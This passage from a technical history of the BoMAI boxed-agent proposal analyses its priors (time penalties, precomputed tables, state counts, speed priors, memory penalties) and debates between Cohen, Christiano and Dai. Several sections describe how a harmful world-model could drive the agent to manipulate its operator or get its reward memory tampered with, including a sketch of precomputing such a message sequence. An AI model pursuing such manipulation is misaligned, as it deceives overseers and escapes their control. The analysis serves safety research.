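The table would be huge. With two actions and ten steps per episode, three episodes already allow about a billion action sequences. But the prior depends only on the length of the shortest program that would print the table, and nobody has to run that program.

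Take $N = 2^{100}$, which needs about 12 bits. At one episode per second since the Big Bang, BoMAI would not yet have reached episode $2^{59}$. Suppose also that looking up the answers takes a million steps per episode.

| Model | Extra description, bits | Steps per episode | Cost of those steps, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | $10^{15}$ | 1,440,000,000,000 |
| Precomputed to episode $2^{100}$ | 12 + constant | $10^{6}$ | 1,443 |

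Christiano's conclusion is right, with $1.44\times10^{12}$ in place of $10^{12}$ if one measures size in bits, but the last step of his argument needs some care. Most numbers that take more than 1.44 trillion bits to describe are far smaller than $BB(10^{12})$. However, at episode $i$ the table can end at any $N \ge i$, and the $N$ with the shortest description takes $\min_{n \ge i} K(n)$ bits. This is the same slowly growing quantity that kept doubt about the lever from vanishing, and it exceeds 1.44 trillion bits only when $i$ reaches a busy beaver number.

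Until then, the time penalty is about the same for the operator model and the memory model. A program can precompute either one, including all the memory model's wrong guesses and restarts, and the two tables take about the same time to read. The difference of 36 billion bits disappears, and which model BoMAI uses depends only on description length. The designers thought the operator model was probably shorter, but they did not want safety to depend on that.

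A stronger penalty makes this worse. With $\beta = 1/2$, the intended model incurs a slowness penalty of $10^{15}$ bits, and precomputed models keep their advantage until about $BB(10^{15})$.

Cohen conceded the point, saying he had thought about precomputed observations but hadn't noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. Christiano suspected that simulated reasoners would also take over during this period. Cohen put the chance of that at one in five, which he called very high for practical purposes. He awarded $90 for the objection, the second-largest prize in the discussion.

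### Charging for the time to write the description

Cohen's suggested repair was to replace the factor $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(s)}$ with

$$\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=s} 2^{-|p|}\,\beta^{\,c\,T(p)},$$

where $T(p)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print the description on the reference machine $U$, and $c$ sets the price of those steps. With $c = 0$, preparation is free again.

The value of $c$ needed to make a precomputed table not worthwhile depends on how many action sequences the table must cover. Suppose simulating one episode takes $T$ steps. A table lowers the model's per-episode computation limit by nearly $T$ steps, and this saving enters the prior once. If BoMAI's actions were somehow available to the program in advance, a table for $d$ episodes would take only $dT$ steps to prepare. The penalty would be $cdT$, so the table would stop being worthwhile when $c$ is above $1/d$.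 If the program has to cover every sequence of actions, with $|A|$ actions and $m$ steps per episode, the work grows to about $|A|^{md}\,T$, and a $c$ above $|A|^{-md}$ is enough.

Cohen proposed $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 1/20$. With these values, tables would be worthwhile for up to 20 episodes if the actions were known in advance. Without that knowledge, they aren't worthwhile for even one episode. With two actions and ten steps, the program must simulate 2,046 steps of the room instead of 10. Even weighted by 1/20, that is about ten times the computation it saves.

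Christiano added that a precomputed model would also have to predict every chance event in the observations, or prepare for all possible outcomes, whose number grows exponentially. Cohen welcomed this point but did not want a design that would fail in a deterministic world.

The repair works as intended against tables, shortening a period of $BB(10^{12})$ episodes to about 20 at most. In May, Cohen and colleagues nevertheless chose to base the weight on the machine's number of states instead.

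### What a theorem about the limit is worth

Cohen's defence of the first prior was that it left the main theorem intact, and this is correct. Every table ends somewhere, and after enough episodes no affordable table is long enough. In the notation of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, where $n$ is an allowance of extra steps over the agent's lifetime and $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the MAP model in episode $i$, the theorem says

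$$\exists\,n_0,\beta_0\;\;\forall\,n>n_0,\;\beta<\beta_0:\quad \Pr\big[\exists\,i_0\;\forall\,i>i_0:\;\hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1.$$

One setting of $\beta$ works against all rival models, but the theorem puts no limit on $i_0$, the episode after which the agent is benign. Under the first prior, $i_0$ could be larger than $BB(10^{12})$ without contradicting the theorem.

Christiano also argued that this kind of theorem is too easy to prove. If BoMAI tampers with its memory, the two models' predictions differ and the wrong one loses weight, so, as with the simulated reasoners, this can happen only finitely many times. After the last time, the agent behaves well. The proof doesn't need the amnesia or the time penalty, only the assumption that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before then.

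Cohen had not looked at it this way, and replied that why an agent behaves well matters, as well as whether it does. Christiano's shortcut relies on trial and error with unsafe policies, and a single trial might be catastrophic. The time penalty was supposed to get rid of the memory model without anyone testing it. That is a good reason to prefer Cohen's proof, but the precomputation objection weakens this advantage most, because under the first prior the time penalty has no effect during any period in which someone might run the agent.

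Cohen also suggested letting the human explorer control the first $E$ episodes, with $E$ large enough for the time penalty to have eliminated the memory models. With the first prior, this could take more than $BB(10^{12})$ episodes. Even with a better prior, BoMAI's predictions would be inaccurate for a period after the handover. Cohen argued that BoMAI could be dangerous during that period only by being confused, as a self-driving car can be, and could not think of a plausible dangerous model for that period. Cohen gave little weight to not being able to think of one, because it had taken him months to notice the memory model.

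Dai asked for a bound on the time until BoMAI became benign. Cohen had none and had not yet thought the question through carefully. The closest thing was the paper's appendix on how to set the parameters. The same question arises for the agent's intelligence, because a small $\beta$ also lowers the accurate model's prior weight. If this model takes $10^{15}$ steps and gains a million bits of evidence per episode over the best fast approximation, it needs 1.44 million episodes to catch up at $\beta = 0.999$ and about 152 million at $\beta = 0.9$. The guarantee in the May paper is far weaker. It limits the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities to a number inversely proportional to the true model's prior weight, which contributes a factor of $2^{1.44\times10^{12}}$ at $\beta = 0.999$. An agent could hand every episode to the human for roughly that many episodes without violating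 the guarantee.

Dai pointed out that $\beta$ might therefore have to fall within a narrow range, since too small a $\beta$ makes the agent useless and too large a $\beta$ may make it unsafe. Cohen proposed starting with a low $\beta$ and raising it, but nobody knew where the safe range ended. Christiano wanted usefulness and safety judged by the same standard. If an agent becomes safe in the limit only because it also becomes hopelessly slow, the limit is a poor guide to the agent people would run. Cohen agreed, but did not think BoMAI's safety came from slowness.

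Cohen tried to connect the limit with finite times, in an argument labelled "shady", by replacing the true probabilities with the best approximation that a model can calculate in $k$ steps. If the agent considered only models that fast, the same theorem might hold with the approximation in place of the true probabilities, and $i_0$ would come much sooner. But the convergence proofs assume that the process generating the data is one of the models, and the percepts still come from the real world, not from the approximation.

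The paper argues informally that eventual good behaviour with probability 1 "doesn't happen by accident" and suggests that everything favours such behaviour from the start. Dai thought this argument would be misleading if simulated reasoners could control the agent before then. Cohen agreed, but doubted that they could. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats the argument and still makes only informal claims about behaviour before the limit.

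The operator can teach the agent that opening the door ends the reward, long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a young agent with a crude model. But the lesson is also consistent with the memory model, because the computer's memory holds zeros for the steps after the door opens, unless someone changes them. Once the agent understands the outside world well enough to see how someone could change them, its safety again depends on which of the two models the prior favours.

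## Counting the states of a Turing machine instead, May 2019

On 30 May 2019, Cohen added a note to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* announcing a revised paper with a new prior. The new prior weighted a world-model by the number of internal states in its Turing machine, rather than by the length of the shortest program that describes the machine. Cohen made the change in response to Christiano, because the first prior behaved strangely at finite times. The change also made one of the paper's assumptions, in Cohen's words, "a bit easier to assess".

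In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a world-model whose machine has $S$ states and may take $\ell$ computation steps per episode has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\beta^{\ell}}{S^{2+\varepsilon}\,(c_1S)^{c_2S}}.$$

There are $(c_1S)^{c_2S}$ machines with $S$ states, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the number of tapes and symbols. Machines with the same number of states get equal prior weight, and the total weight for each $S$ falls slightly faster than $1/S^2$. The time penalty $\beta^\ell$ is unchanged.

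An exponent just above 1 would keep the total weight finite, but the proofs also require finite entropy, because the bound on exploration is proportional to it. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify a model. Identifying one machine with $S$ states takes about $c_2S\log(c_1S)$ bits. Multiplying this by the weight $S^{-2-\varepsilon}$ gives terms of order $S^{-1-\varepsilon}\log S$, whose sum is finite only if $\varepsilon > 0$.

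### What a state costs

The two-symbol machines of the busy beaver contest make a convenient small version of this prior. A machine with $n$ states has $2n$ table entries, and each entry specifies a symbol to write, a direction, and either a next state or a halt. That makes $4(n+1)$ possibilities per entry and $(4(n+1))^{2n}$ machines, so singling one out costs

$$2n\log_2\!\big(4(n+1)\big)\ \text{bits},$$

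or about 46 bits at $n=5$ and 1,730 at $n=100$. (The falling share for each size adds another 5 and 13 bits, which matter little.) One more state costs 12 bits at $n=5$ and 20 bits at $n=100$.

Any of these machines can serve as a model of the lever. Let it take one step per pull, and let it predict a payout for every step it takes and none after it has halted. A machine that never halts is then *Always*, and a machine that halts on step $N$ is *Until-N*. The busy beaver values put a minimum price on each switch:

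| States | Latest step at which a machine can halt | Cost of one machine, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 107 | 35 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | 46 |
| 6 | more than $10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow10\uparrow\uparrow8.1$ | 58 |

Blanchard and colleagues proved the five-state value in the proof assistant Coq. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), volunteers finished translating the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026, after Claude helped with all but two of the machines. The six-state figure is BusyBeaverWiki's latest lower bound.

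When we count states, *Always* takes 6 bits, because one state is enough. A switch at step $2^{20}$ takes at least 46 bits, because no machine with four or fewer states can run past step 107 and still halt. The same lower bound applies to a switch at a random step nearby. Under a description-length prior, the switch at $2^{20}$ took about 9 bits more than *Always*, and the switch at a random step took about 29 more, ignoring constants.

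Simple times regain their advantage at larger numbers. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ machines with at most 62 states, so for most steps between $2^{1000}$ and $2^{1001}$, a machine that halts there needs at least 63 states and takes at least 1,008 bits to specify. A machine that halts at or very near step $2^{1000}$ only has to store the exponent and count. If 30 states are enough for that, it takes 417 bits to specify. Changing the prior therefore does not remove the spikes of doubt at round numbers.

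### What most small machines do

Equal shares within each size do not mean equal shares for each behaviour. The 20,736 machines with two states can mostly be sorted by hand. The first entry a machine uses, for state A reading a blank cell, leads to a halt in a third of the tables. In another third the machine stays in state A and moves in one direction over blank cells forever. In the last third it enters state B on a blank cell, and there too a third of the tables halt at once. Following the remaining cases for one more step gives this tally:

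| The machine halts | Number of tables | Share |
|---|---|---|
| on step 1 | 6,912 | 33% |
| on step 2 | 2,304 | 11% |
| on step 3 | 384 | 2% |
| on steps 4 to 6 | at most 1,056 | at most 5% |
| never | at least 10,080 | at least 49% |

A machine that halts on step 1 uses only one of the four entries in its table, and the other three can contain anything. Simple behaviours leave more entries unused, so more tables produce them.

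The effect grows quickly with the number of states. There are about $6.3\times10^{13}$ tables with five states, but Blanchard and colleagues had to examine only 181,385,789 machines to settle all of them. Each of these machines represents about 350,000 tables on average, which differ from it only in the names of the states, in having left and right swapped, or in entries the machine never uses.

In the early 2010s, Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and Fernando Soler-Toscano used computers to count how often small Turing machines leave each string on their tapes when they halt. Short and regular strings appeared most often. They could stop every four-state machine after 107 steps, knowing that any still running would never halt. For five-state machines they had to choose a cut-off, because nobody had yet proved the value of $BB(5)$.

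These tallies support a Bayes mixture built on state counts, because a mixture adds up the weights of all the tables that behave alike. They are much less relevant to BoMAI, which picks a single machine as its MAP model and counts every two-state machine as 14 bits, however many others behave the same way.

### Paying for the table

Christiano's precomputed table had a small complexity penalty under the first prior because the penalty depended only on the length of a program that could print the table. The May prior uses no such program, so any information a machine uses without computing it must be in its transition table, where every entry adds to the penalty.

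Suppose there are two actions, ten steps per episode, four percepts and no chance events. A machine that looks up each percept instead of calculating it needs a separate state for each sequence of actions so far, so one episode takes $1+2+4+\dots+512 = 1{,}023$ states. Each state has one entry per action, and the four combinations of symbol and direction can stand for the four percepts, so the cost formula applies unchanged.

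| Episodes in the table | States | Cost, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 24,552 |
| 2 | 1,048,575 | 46 million |
| 3 | 1.07 billion | 69 billion |
| 4 | 1.1 trillion | 92 trillion |

With $\beta=0.999$, avoiding $10^{15}$ steps of simulation saves 1.44 trillion bits, which is enough to justify a table for three episodes but not four. Under the first prior, the corresponding limit was larger than $BB(10^{12})$. A harsher time penalty also no longer raises the limit much. At $\beta=1/2$ the saving is $10^{15}$ bits, enough for four episodes but not five.

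The two priors price the three kinds of model as follows, with constants left out of the middle column:

| World-model | Description length, bits | State count, bits |
|---|---|---|
| *Always* | 0 | 6 |
| Switch at step $2^{20}$ | 9 | at least 46 |
| Table for four episodes | about 4, plus the laws of physics | 92 trillion |

The last figure is for a world in which every sequence of actions leads to a different future. If many sequences lead to the same future, their branches can share states and the table is smaller.

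A machine with few states could also calculate the table at the start and store it on its work tape. The May prior counts those steps, except for a one-off allowance that each world-model has, in addition to its limit per episode, for setting up the simulation. Preparing a table for one episode means simulating 2,046 steps of the room, which takes about $2\times10^{17}$ steps of computation, and a second episode multiplies the work by a thousand. An allowance of ordinary size therefore covers one episode at most.

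A larger allowance delays the penalty on slow models. The memory model, which predicts what the computer's memory will hold a year later, exceeds the operator model's budget by perhaps $2.5\times10^{13}$ steps per episode. With an allowance of $2\times10^{17}$ steps, it could run for 8,000 episodes before the penalty applied. The paper's appendix gives this as the reason not to make the allowance very large.

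### A penalty that can be calculated

Since tables no longer cancel the time penalty, the designers could work out how strong it has to be. For all they knew, the operator model needed fewer states than the memory model, and they took its shorter algorithm as weak evidence of this, but they were not willing to rely on it. Suppose instead that the memory model has at most $s$ states and the operator model at most $\alpha$ times as many. If the memory model needs $c'$ extra steps per episode, the time penalty outweighs its advantage in size when

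$$\beta^{c'} < \alpha^{-\alpha c_2 s}\,(c_1 s)^{(1-\alpha)c_2 s}.$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of the two prior weights with the time penalty and the minor factor $S^{-2-\varepsilon}$ left out.

With the constants of the two-symbol machines, $s=1{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, the memory model's advantage is about 28,000 bits. Spread over $2.5\times10^{13}$ steps, this requires $\beta$ to be only about $8\times10^{-10}$ below 1. The penalty for the accurate model's $10^{15}$ steps would then be 1.1 million bits instead of 1.44 trillion. An agent with this setting would need about a millionth as much evidence to prefer the accurate model to a fast, crude one. This gain depends on finding trustworthy values for $s$ and $\alpha$, and nobody has written either machine.

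### The universal machine as a rival

Cohen had considered machine size earlier in the discussion but rejected it, worried that universal Turing machines would dominate a prior favouring machines with few states. That would defeat the purpose of using a MAP model.

BoMAI's machines have a noise tape full of random bits, so that a model can include chance events. A universal machine can read those bits as a program and run it. As with Solomonoff's coin flips, this one machine then gives every history the same probability as the whole mixture. It may also be small. Let $C(n)$ be the cost of a machine with $n$ states, and suppose the environment $\mu$ has a machine with $S_\mu$ states and a program of $K$ bits for a universal machine with $S_U$ states. By dominance, the universal machine gives any history $h$ at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The ratio of their posterior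 weights is therefore

$$\frac{w(U)\,U(h)}{w(\mu)\,\mu(h)} \;\ge\; 2^{\,C(S_\mu)-C(S_U)-K},$$

before any charge for time. The right-hand side does not contain the data. If the exponent is positive, no amount of evidence will ever put the direct model ahead.

A positive exponent is easy to get because large transition tables use more bits than necessary. In a long routine, state 57 usually leads to state 58, yet the prior treats every next state as equally likely. If the direct machine has 1,000 states (23,900 bits), a program could do the same in 10,000 bits, and the universal machine has 20 states (256 bits), then the exponent is about 13,700.

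BoMAI would then plan with a mixture, and the models it was meant to keep apart could jointly influence its choices. How much that matters depends on the rewards at stake. Suppose an honest answer is worth 6 in an episode, and a manipulative one is worth 5.9 according to the operator models and 10 according to the memory models. The agent chooses manipulation once the memory models hold more than about 2.4% of the mixture's weight. A MAP agent would ignore the memory models at that weight.

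The time penalty offers some protection, because interpreting a program is slower than running a machine built for the job. If interpretation takes 100 steps for every step of the direct machine, then at $\beta=0.999$ the penalty for the delay exceeds 13,700 bits once the direct machine needs about 96,000 steps per episode. The universal machine could therefore be the MAP model early on, while the best models are fast approximations, but not by the time BoMAI simulates the room in detail.

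Christiano's remark about simulated reasoners weakens this protection, because a general program needs only the innermost part of one loop built in to run nearly as fast as a specialised one. A universal machine with 100 extra states for that loop might run only 0.001% slower than the direct machine. Over $10^{15}$ steps, the delay still adds a penalty of 14 million bits at $\beta=0.999$. Under the milder penalty that would have been enough against the memory model, the delay adds only 11 bits, and the universal machine is favoured by more than 11,000 bits. A setting that lets the agent learn quickly may therefore bring the mixture back.

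Cohen does not mention the problem in the note of 30 May. Cohen's original reasoning for rejecting machine size still seems right for weak time penalties.

### Few states, very long runs

The new prior also leaves the agent slow to lose its doubts about the lever, since the six-state record holder still takes only 58 bits to specify. The time penalty makes no difference, because the machine takes only one step per pull.

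There is also no known limit to how late the switch could come. In 1964 the longest known run for six states was 436 steps. By 1990 it was about $8.7\times10^{15}$, and by 2022 it was a power tower of more than fifteen tens. Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025) describes how one contributor broke the record in June 2025 and again nine days later. According to BusyBeaverWiki, in March 2026 somebody found a 13-state machine, which takes 151 bits to describe, that runs for more steps than Graham's number, a number far too large to write as an ordinary power tower.

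BusyBeaverWiki lists a larger machine, from February 2026, with 372 states, or about 7,800 bits. It never halts, but Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove this. As a model of the lever, the machine makes the same predictions as *Always* at every step, but an agent that reasoned only from those axioms could never prove that it does.

These late switches hardly affect BoMAI's next prediction. *Always* takes 6 bits and its surviving rivals take 58 or more, so *Always* is the MAP model throughout the run. The switches do matter for any claim about when the agent will have made its last mistake.

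### Green, grue and the untried message

Cohen now found the Natural Prior Assumption easier to assess. A commenter in the thread renamed it the No Grue Assumption, after a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about the emeralds still in the ground. "Grue" looks more complicated because its definition mentions a date, but a person who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

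For world-models, the assumption is roughly that the prior does not favour models that follow one rule in situations the agent has met and another elsewhere. Cohen relied on it to exclude Dai's simulated aliens, who predict well and then turn against the agent. Whether the assumption holds for a description-length prior depends on the reference machine, which plays the role of the language. The commenter doubted that any reference machine would satisfy it. Cohen answered that a machine could translate each program into an English description and then run whatever the description specifies. Cohen also noted that a weaker assumption covering only models that already predict accurately would be enough, since English is a good language for describing events that arise from human civilisation.

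Counting states removes the need to choose a reference machine. This makes the question more definite, because anyone can count the states of two given machines. It also means Cohen's answer no longer works, because nobody can choose a language that makes the assumption true.

For the lever, *Always* corresponds to green and *Until-N* to grue. They tie at the smallest size, since 32 of the 64 one-state machines never halt and the other 32 halt on the first step, at 6 bits each. The second pull breaks the tie. After 108 payouts, the smallest surviving grue model has five states and needs about 40 bits more than *Always*, so the assumption holds here by a wide margin.

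The state-count prior does worse when the exception concerns an action instead of a date. BoMAI's actions are lines of text, and in the May paper the action tape has a separate symbol for every possible action, so each state needs at least one table entry for every message the agent could send. Suppose an accurate model is altered so that its entry for a single untried message leads to an existing state that gives a reward of 1. This adds no states, so the altered model has the same prior weight as the original. A description-length prior would normally penalize the alteration by about 47 bits if the message had ten letters, because the model would have to specify that message. Under the state-count prior, a tie-break decides which of the two models BoMAI uses.

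If the altered model predicts a high reward for sending the message, BoMAI will send it and test the prediction. There are about $1.4\times10^{14}$ ten-letter messages, so it could keep testing such predictions for a long time. If the altered model predicts no reward, BoMAI will not send the message, and only the human explorer might correct the model.

The same alphabet upsets the balance between size and time. With ten-letter messages, a single extra state adds more than $10^{14}$ table entries and more than $10^{14}$ bits. The time penalty against the memory model was 36 billion bits per episode's limit at $\beta=0.999$, so a difference of one state in the memory model's favour would outweigh it. Spelling out each message in binary would fix most of this, because each state would need only a few entries and picking out one message would take extra states. But then whether the prior allows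 grue would depend on how the designer lays out a tape.

The number of symbols matters in a similar way. Drozd (2025), in *BBB(3, 3) > 10 ↑↑ 6*, lists the longest known runs for machines with various numbers of states and symbols. The longest run is 107 steps for four states and two symbols, but 3,932,964 steps for two states and four symbols, although both kinds of machine have tables of eight entries. A switch at step $2^{20}$ needs at least five states and 46 bits on two-symbol machines, but at least two states and 37 bits on four-symbol machines.

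Counting the states of a given machine is easy, but the No Grue Assumption compares the smallest machines for two kinds of behaviour. To show that a machine is the smallest of its kind, one has to know what all the smaller ones do. Nobody had worked this out for five-state machines until 2024. Some six-state machines are still undecided, and deciding one of them means solving a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeatedly halving and tripling numbers. A model of a room with a person in it would have at least thousands of states. Cohen's "a bit easier" is therefore fair for comparing two machines that somebody has built, but not when the comparison includes machines nobody has thought of.

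## Charging for time and memory, 2002 to 2021

Both of BoMAI's 2019 priors penalized a world-model for its running time as well as its size. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) had already proposed a time penalty, for a different reason. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable because nobody can tell how long to wait for a short program to print something, and Schmidhuber wanted a prior that a computer could approximate to any accuracy. He assumed that all the data that take more than $t$ steps to compute, even by the fastest method, have a combined prior probability inversely proportional to $t$.

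### One bit for every doubling of time

A random procedure called GUESS turns this rule into a prior. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the report from 2000 on which Schmidhuber based the paper, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Toss a coin until it comes up heads. If this takes $i$ tosses, the time budget is $2^i$ steps.
2. Run the reference machine. Whenever it asks for another bit of its program, toss the coin to supply the bit and halve the budget.
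3. Stop when the machine has used up its budget.

The prior probability of a string is the chance that the output begins with it. The coin supplies the right bits for a program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Each bit read halves the step budget, so if the program needs $t$ steps, the original budget must have been at least $2^{\ell}t$, which has a probability of about $2^{-\ell}/t$. The program therefore adds about $2^{-2\ell}/t$ to the prior. An extra bit of length divides this contribution by four, and doubling the running time halves it.

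Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that counts length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs that print $x$ and $t(p,x)$ is the time that $p$ takes to do so. A 100-bit program that needs a million steps costs 220 bits under Schmidhuber's prior and 120 under the variant.

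When two programs print the same data, the ratio of their weights stays constant under a description-length prior but can change under a speed prior, even though the data doesn't distinguish them. If one program takes $n$ steps to print $n$ bits and another takes $n^2$, the faster program's weight relative to the slower one's has grown by about 20 bits after a million bits of data.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that a deterministic machine with limited resources produces everything we observe. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* draws two unusual predictions about physics from this assumption. The first is that a short and fast pseudorandom generator determines when each neutron decays. This is hard to refute because, as Schmidhuber concedes, nobody can say in advance how long a search for the generator would take. The second is that the universe has at most a $2^{-n}$ chance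 of lasting $2^n$ times longer than it has so far, unless its early states were much harder to compute than its later ones.

### What the charge buys and what it costs

To approximate a speed prior, one can run all programs in phases, giving a program of length $\ell$ $2^{k-\ell}$ steps in phase $k$. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the weight not yet counted after $k$ phases is at most $2^{-k}$. The calculation can stop once this is a small fraction of the weight found so far. Some program contains the string and prints it, so an $n$-bit string has a weight of at least about $2^{-2n}$, and a little over $2n$ phases are enough. For 20 bits of data, this takes about $10^{14}$ steps.

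For the variant, the bound on what is missing after $k$ phases is $2/(k+1)$, because many long but fast programs may still contribute. Getting the same 20 bits therefore takes more than two million phases, the last of which takes over $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

Filan and colleagues proved the following results, in which "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data (polynomial time).

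| | Schmidhuber's prior | The 2016 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate it on any data | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on data that a fast program prints | polynomial | exponential |
| Mistakes on such data | of order $\log n$ | of order $\log n$ |
| Guarantee for random data | unknown | yes, if the probabilities are fast to estimate |

Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that works on all data. The proof is much like the proof that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, with fast programs in place of computable ones.

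The drawback of computability is that the limit on mistakes grows with the amount of data. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps.

| Bits of data | Cap under Solomonoff's prior | Cap under the variant | Cap under Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| $10^{12}$ | 100 | 180 | 280 |

That is a small increase. But if the program needs $2^n$ steps, the variant's cap is $100+n$, which is more than the number of predictions, so the cap doesn't guarantee any learning.

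Random data are harder for Schmidhuber's prior because a program has to contain the outcomes of the chance events, and the bits that record those outcomes also count twice. For a fair coin, the bound on the prior's excess loss grows by one bit per toss. Filan and colleagues suspect that their guarantee for random data does not hold for this prior.

A time penalty does little to reduce doubt about late surprises. Until it switches to 1s, the 400-bit program that prints a 0 for each step of a busy beaver needs only a constant factor more time than "print 0 forever". The two programs therefore get nearly the same time penalty, and doubt about whether the 0s will continue persists. Doubt is also still higher at round-numbered steps such as $2^{20}$, because these numbers are quick to compute. The penalty does remove the advantage of precomputed tables, because $t$ includes every step from the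 program's start.

### A fixed charge against growing evidence

A speed prior would not have solved BoMAI's problem. The memory model, which predicts what the computer's memory will hold a year later, might be only 2.5% slower than the operator model. A speed prior adds a penalty of one bit each time the running time doubles, so this difference would add only 0.036 bits. BoMAI's factor $\beta^{\ell}$ instead penalizes every step, so at $\beta = 0.999$ the penalty for $10^{15}$ steps is 1.44 trillion bits, compared with 50 under the speed prior.

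Even a penalty this steep enters the prior only once, while evidence arrives in every episode. Suppose four models predict the operator's replies, with the computing requirements and losses below. Loss is the number of extra bits per episode compared with the full simulation. The comparison ignores differences in description length.

| World-model | Steps per episode | Loss per episode, bits | MAP model from, $\beta=1/2$ | MAP model from, $\beta=0.999$ |
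|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | $10^3$ | 1,000 | the start | the start |
| Crude statistics | $10^6$ | 500 | episode 2,000 | episode 3 |
| Fast approximation of the room | $10^{10}$ | 100 | episode 25 million | episode 36,000 |
| Full simulation | $10^{15}$ | 0 | episode 10 trillion | episode 14 billion |

A smaller $\beta$ lengthens the timetable without changing the order. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen said that a severely penalized agent would predict random bits for a long time and would not be dangerous. That seems right for the first row, because an agent that expects the same coin flips whatever it does has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The risk comes in the middle rows, where the model is good enough to support a plan but may still be wrong about the plan's effects.

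Cohen also suggested a way to handle the cases in the middle rows. The designers would exclude every model that takes fewer than $s$ steps per episode, multiply $s$ by a constant factor after each episode, and stop once the agent performed at a human level. Cohen expected that some factor well above 1 would be safe, provided a harmful model always takes at least some fixed multiple of its harmless counterpart's time. This depends on the designers knowing that multiple and being able to recognise easily when the agent reaches human level.

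### Two work tapes

On 17 February 2020, a new note on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described the prior as "totally different, and much better". BoMAI no longer needed the antechamber with the amnesia drug or the No Grue Assumption. In the published version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the prior penalizes memory use instead of computation time.

Each machine now has two work tapes. One has $L$ cells and the other is unlimited. During an episode, the machine reads actions, writes percepts and calculates on the short tape, but it cannot move along the long one. Between episodes it can use the long tape for as much time as it likes, but it cannot write any percepts. If $v_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th machine, the prior weight of a world-model is proportional to

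$$v_k\,\beta^{L}.$$

The paper leaves $v_k$ open, requiring only that the whole prior have finite entropy.

The operator model has to track only the room during an episode. It can put off simulating events outside until the episode is over, when memory use is not penalized. The memory model must write each reward during the episode, and the reward depends on what the agent's messages will lead to outside, so the model has to simulate some of the outside world on the short tape. The argument in the 2019 versions relied on part of the memory model's work being useless. This version requires only that the memory model do the work during the episode, when memory use is penalized.

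The free phase gives a model a new opportunity to precompute results for the next episode, but they must fit on the short tape. With two actions, ten steps and four percepts, a table of answers for every sequence of actions has 2,046 entries of two bits each and takes 4,092 cells. A simulation of a room with a person in it would surely take more. The operator model and the memory model could then both use tables of the same size, and the penalty for memory would not separate them. BoMAI's text messages largely prevent this, because with ten-letter messages a table for just two steps has about $2\times10^{28}$ entries.

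A much smaller preparation might still work. Between episodes, a harmful model could search for one sequence of ten messages that would lead somebody to tamper with the memory, and copy that sequence onto the short tape. During the episode it would simulate only the room, but predict a reward of 1 at every step if the agent sent exactly those messages. The sequence takes 470 cells, however large the outside world is.

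### How the charge excludes large models

Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate world-model whose short tape has $L_\mu$ cells. Lemma 1 of the paper states that, as $\beta$ goes to 0, the probability goes to 1 that from some episode on the MAP model uses no more than $L_\mu$ cells. The proof has three steps:

1. Combine all the models with longer tapes into a single weighted average, $\rho$.
2. When the percepts come from $\mu$, the ratio $\rho(h)/\mu(h)$ starts at 1 and its expected value never rises. The chance that it reaches a level $c$ infinitely often is therefore at most $1/c$.
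3. A model with a longer tape can be the MAP model only while this ratio is at least $w(\mu)/w(\rho)$. If $v$ is the weight of $\mu$'s machine, then
$$\frac{w(\mu)}{w(\rho)} = \frac{v\,\beta^{L_\mu}}{\beta^{L_\mu+1}+\beta^{L_\mu+2}+\dots} = \frac{v\,(1-\beta)}{\beta},$$
which grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

To keep the risk below 1%, this last number must be at least 100. If the accurate machine takes 10,000 bits to single out, so that $v = 2^{-10{,}000}$, the penalty for each memory cell must be about 10,007 bits. The penalty is this large because the proof allows for rivals with just one extra cell. If every harmful model needed many more cells than $\mu$, a smaller penalty would be enough. Suppose $\mu$ needs $10^{15}$ cells and gains a million bits of evidence per episode over the best small model.

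| Extra cells a harmful model needs | Charge per cell, bits | Charge on $\mu$, bits | Episodes until $\mu$ catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,007 | $10^{19}$ | 10 trillion |
| 470 | 21 | $2\times10^{16}$ | 21 billion |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{7}$ | 10 |

The design looks practical in the last row and hopeless in the first two. Which row applies depends on the minimum memory a harmful model needs, which the paper does not estimate in Lemma 1 or elsewhere.

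### From small to benign

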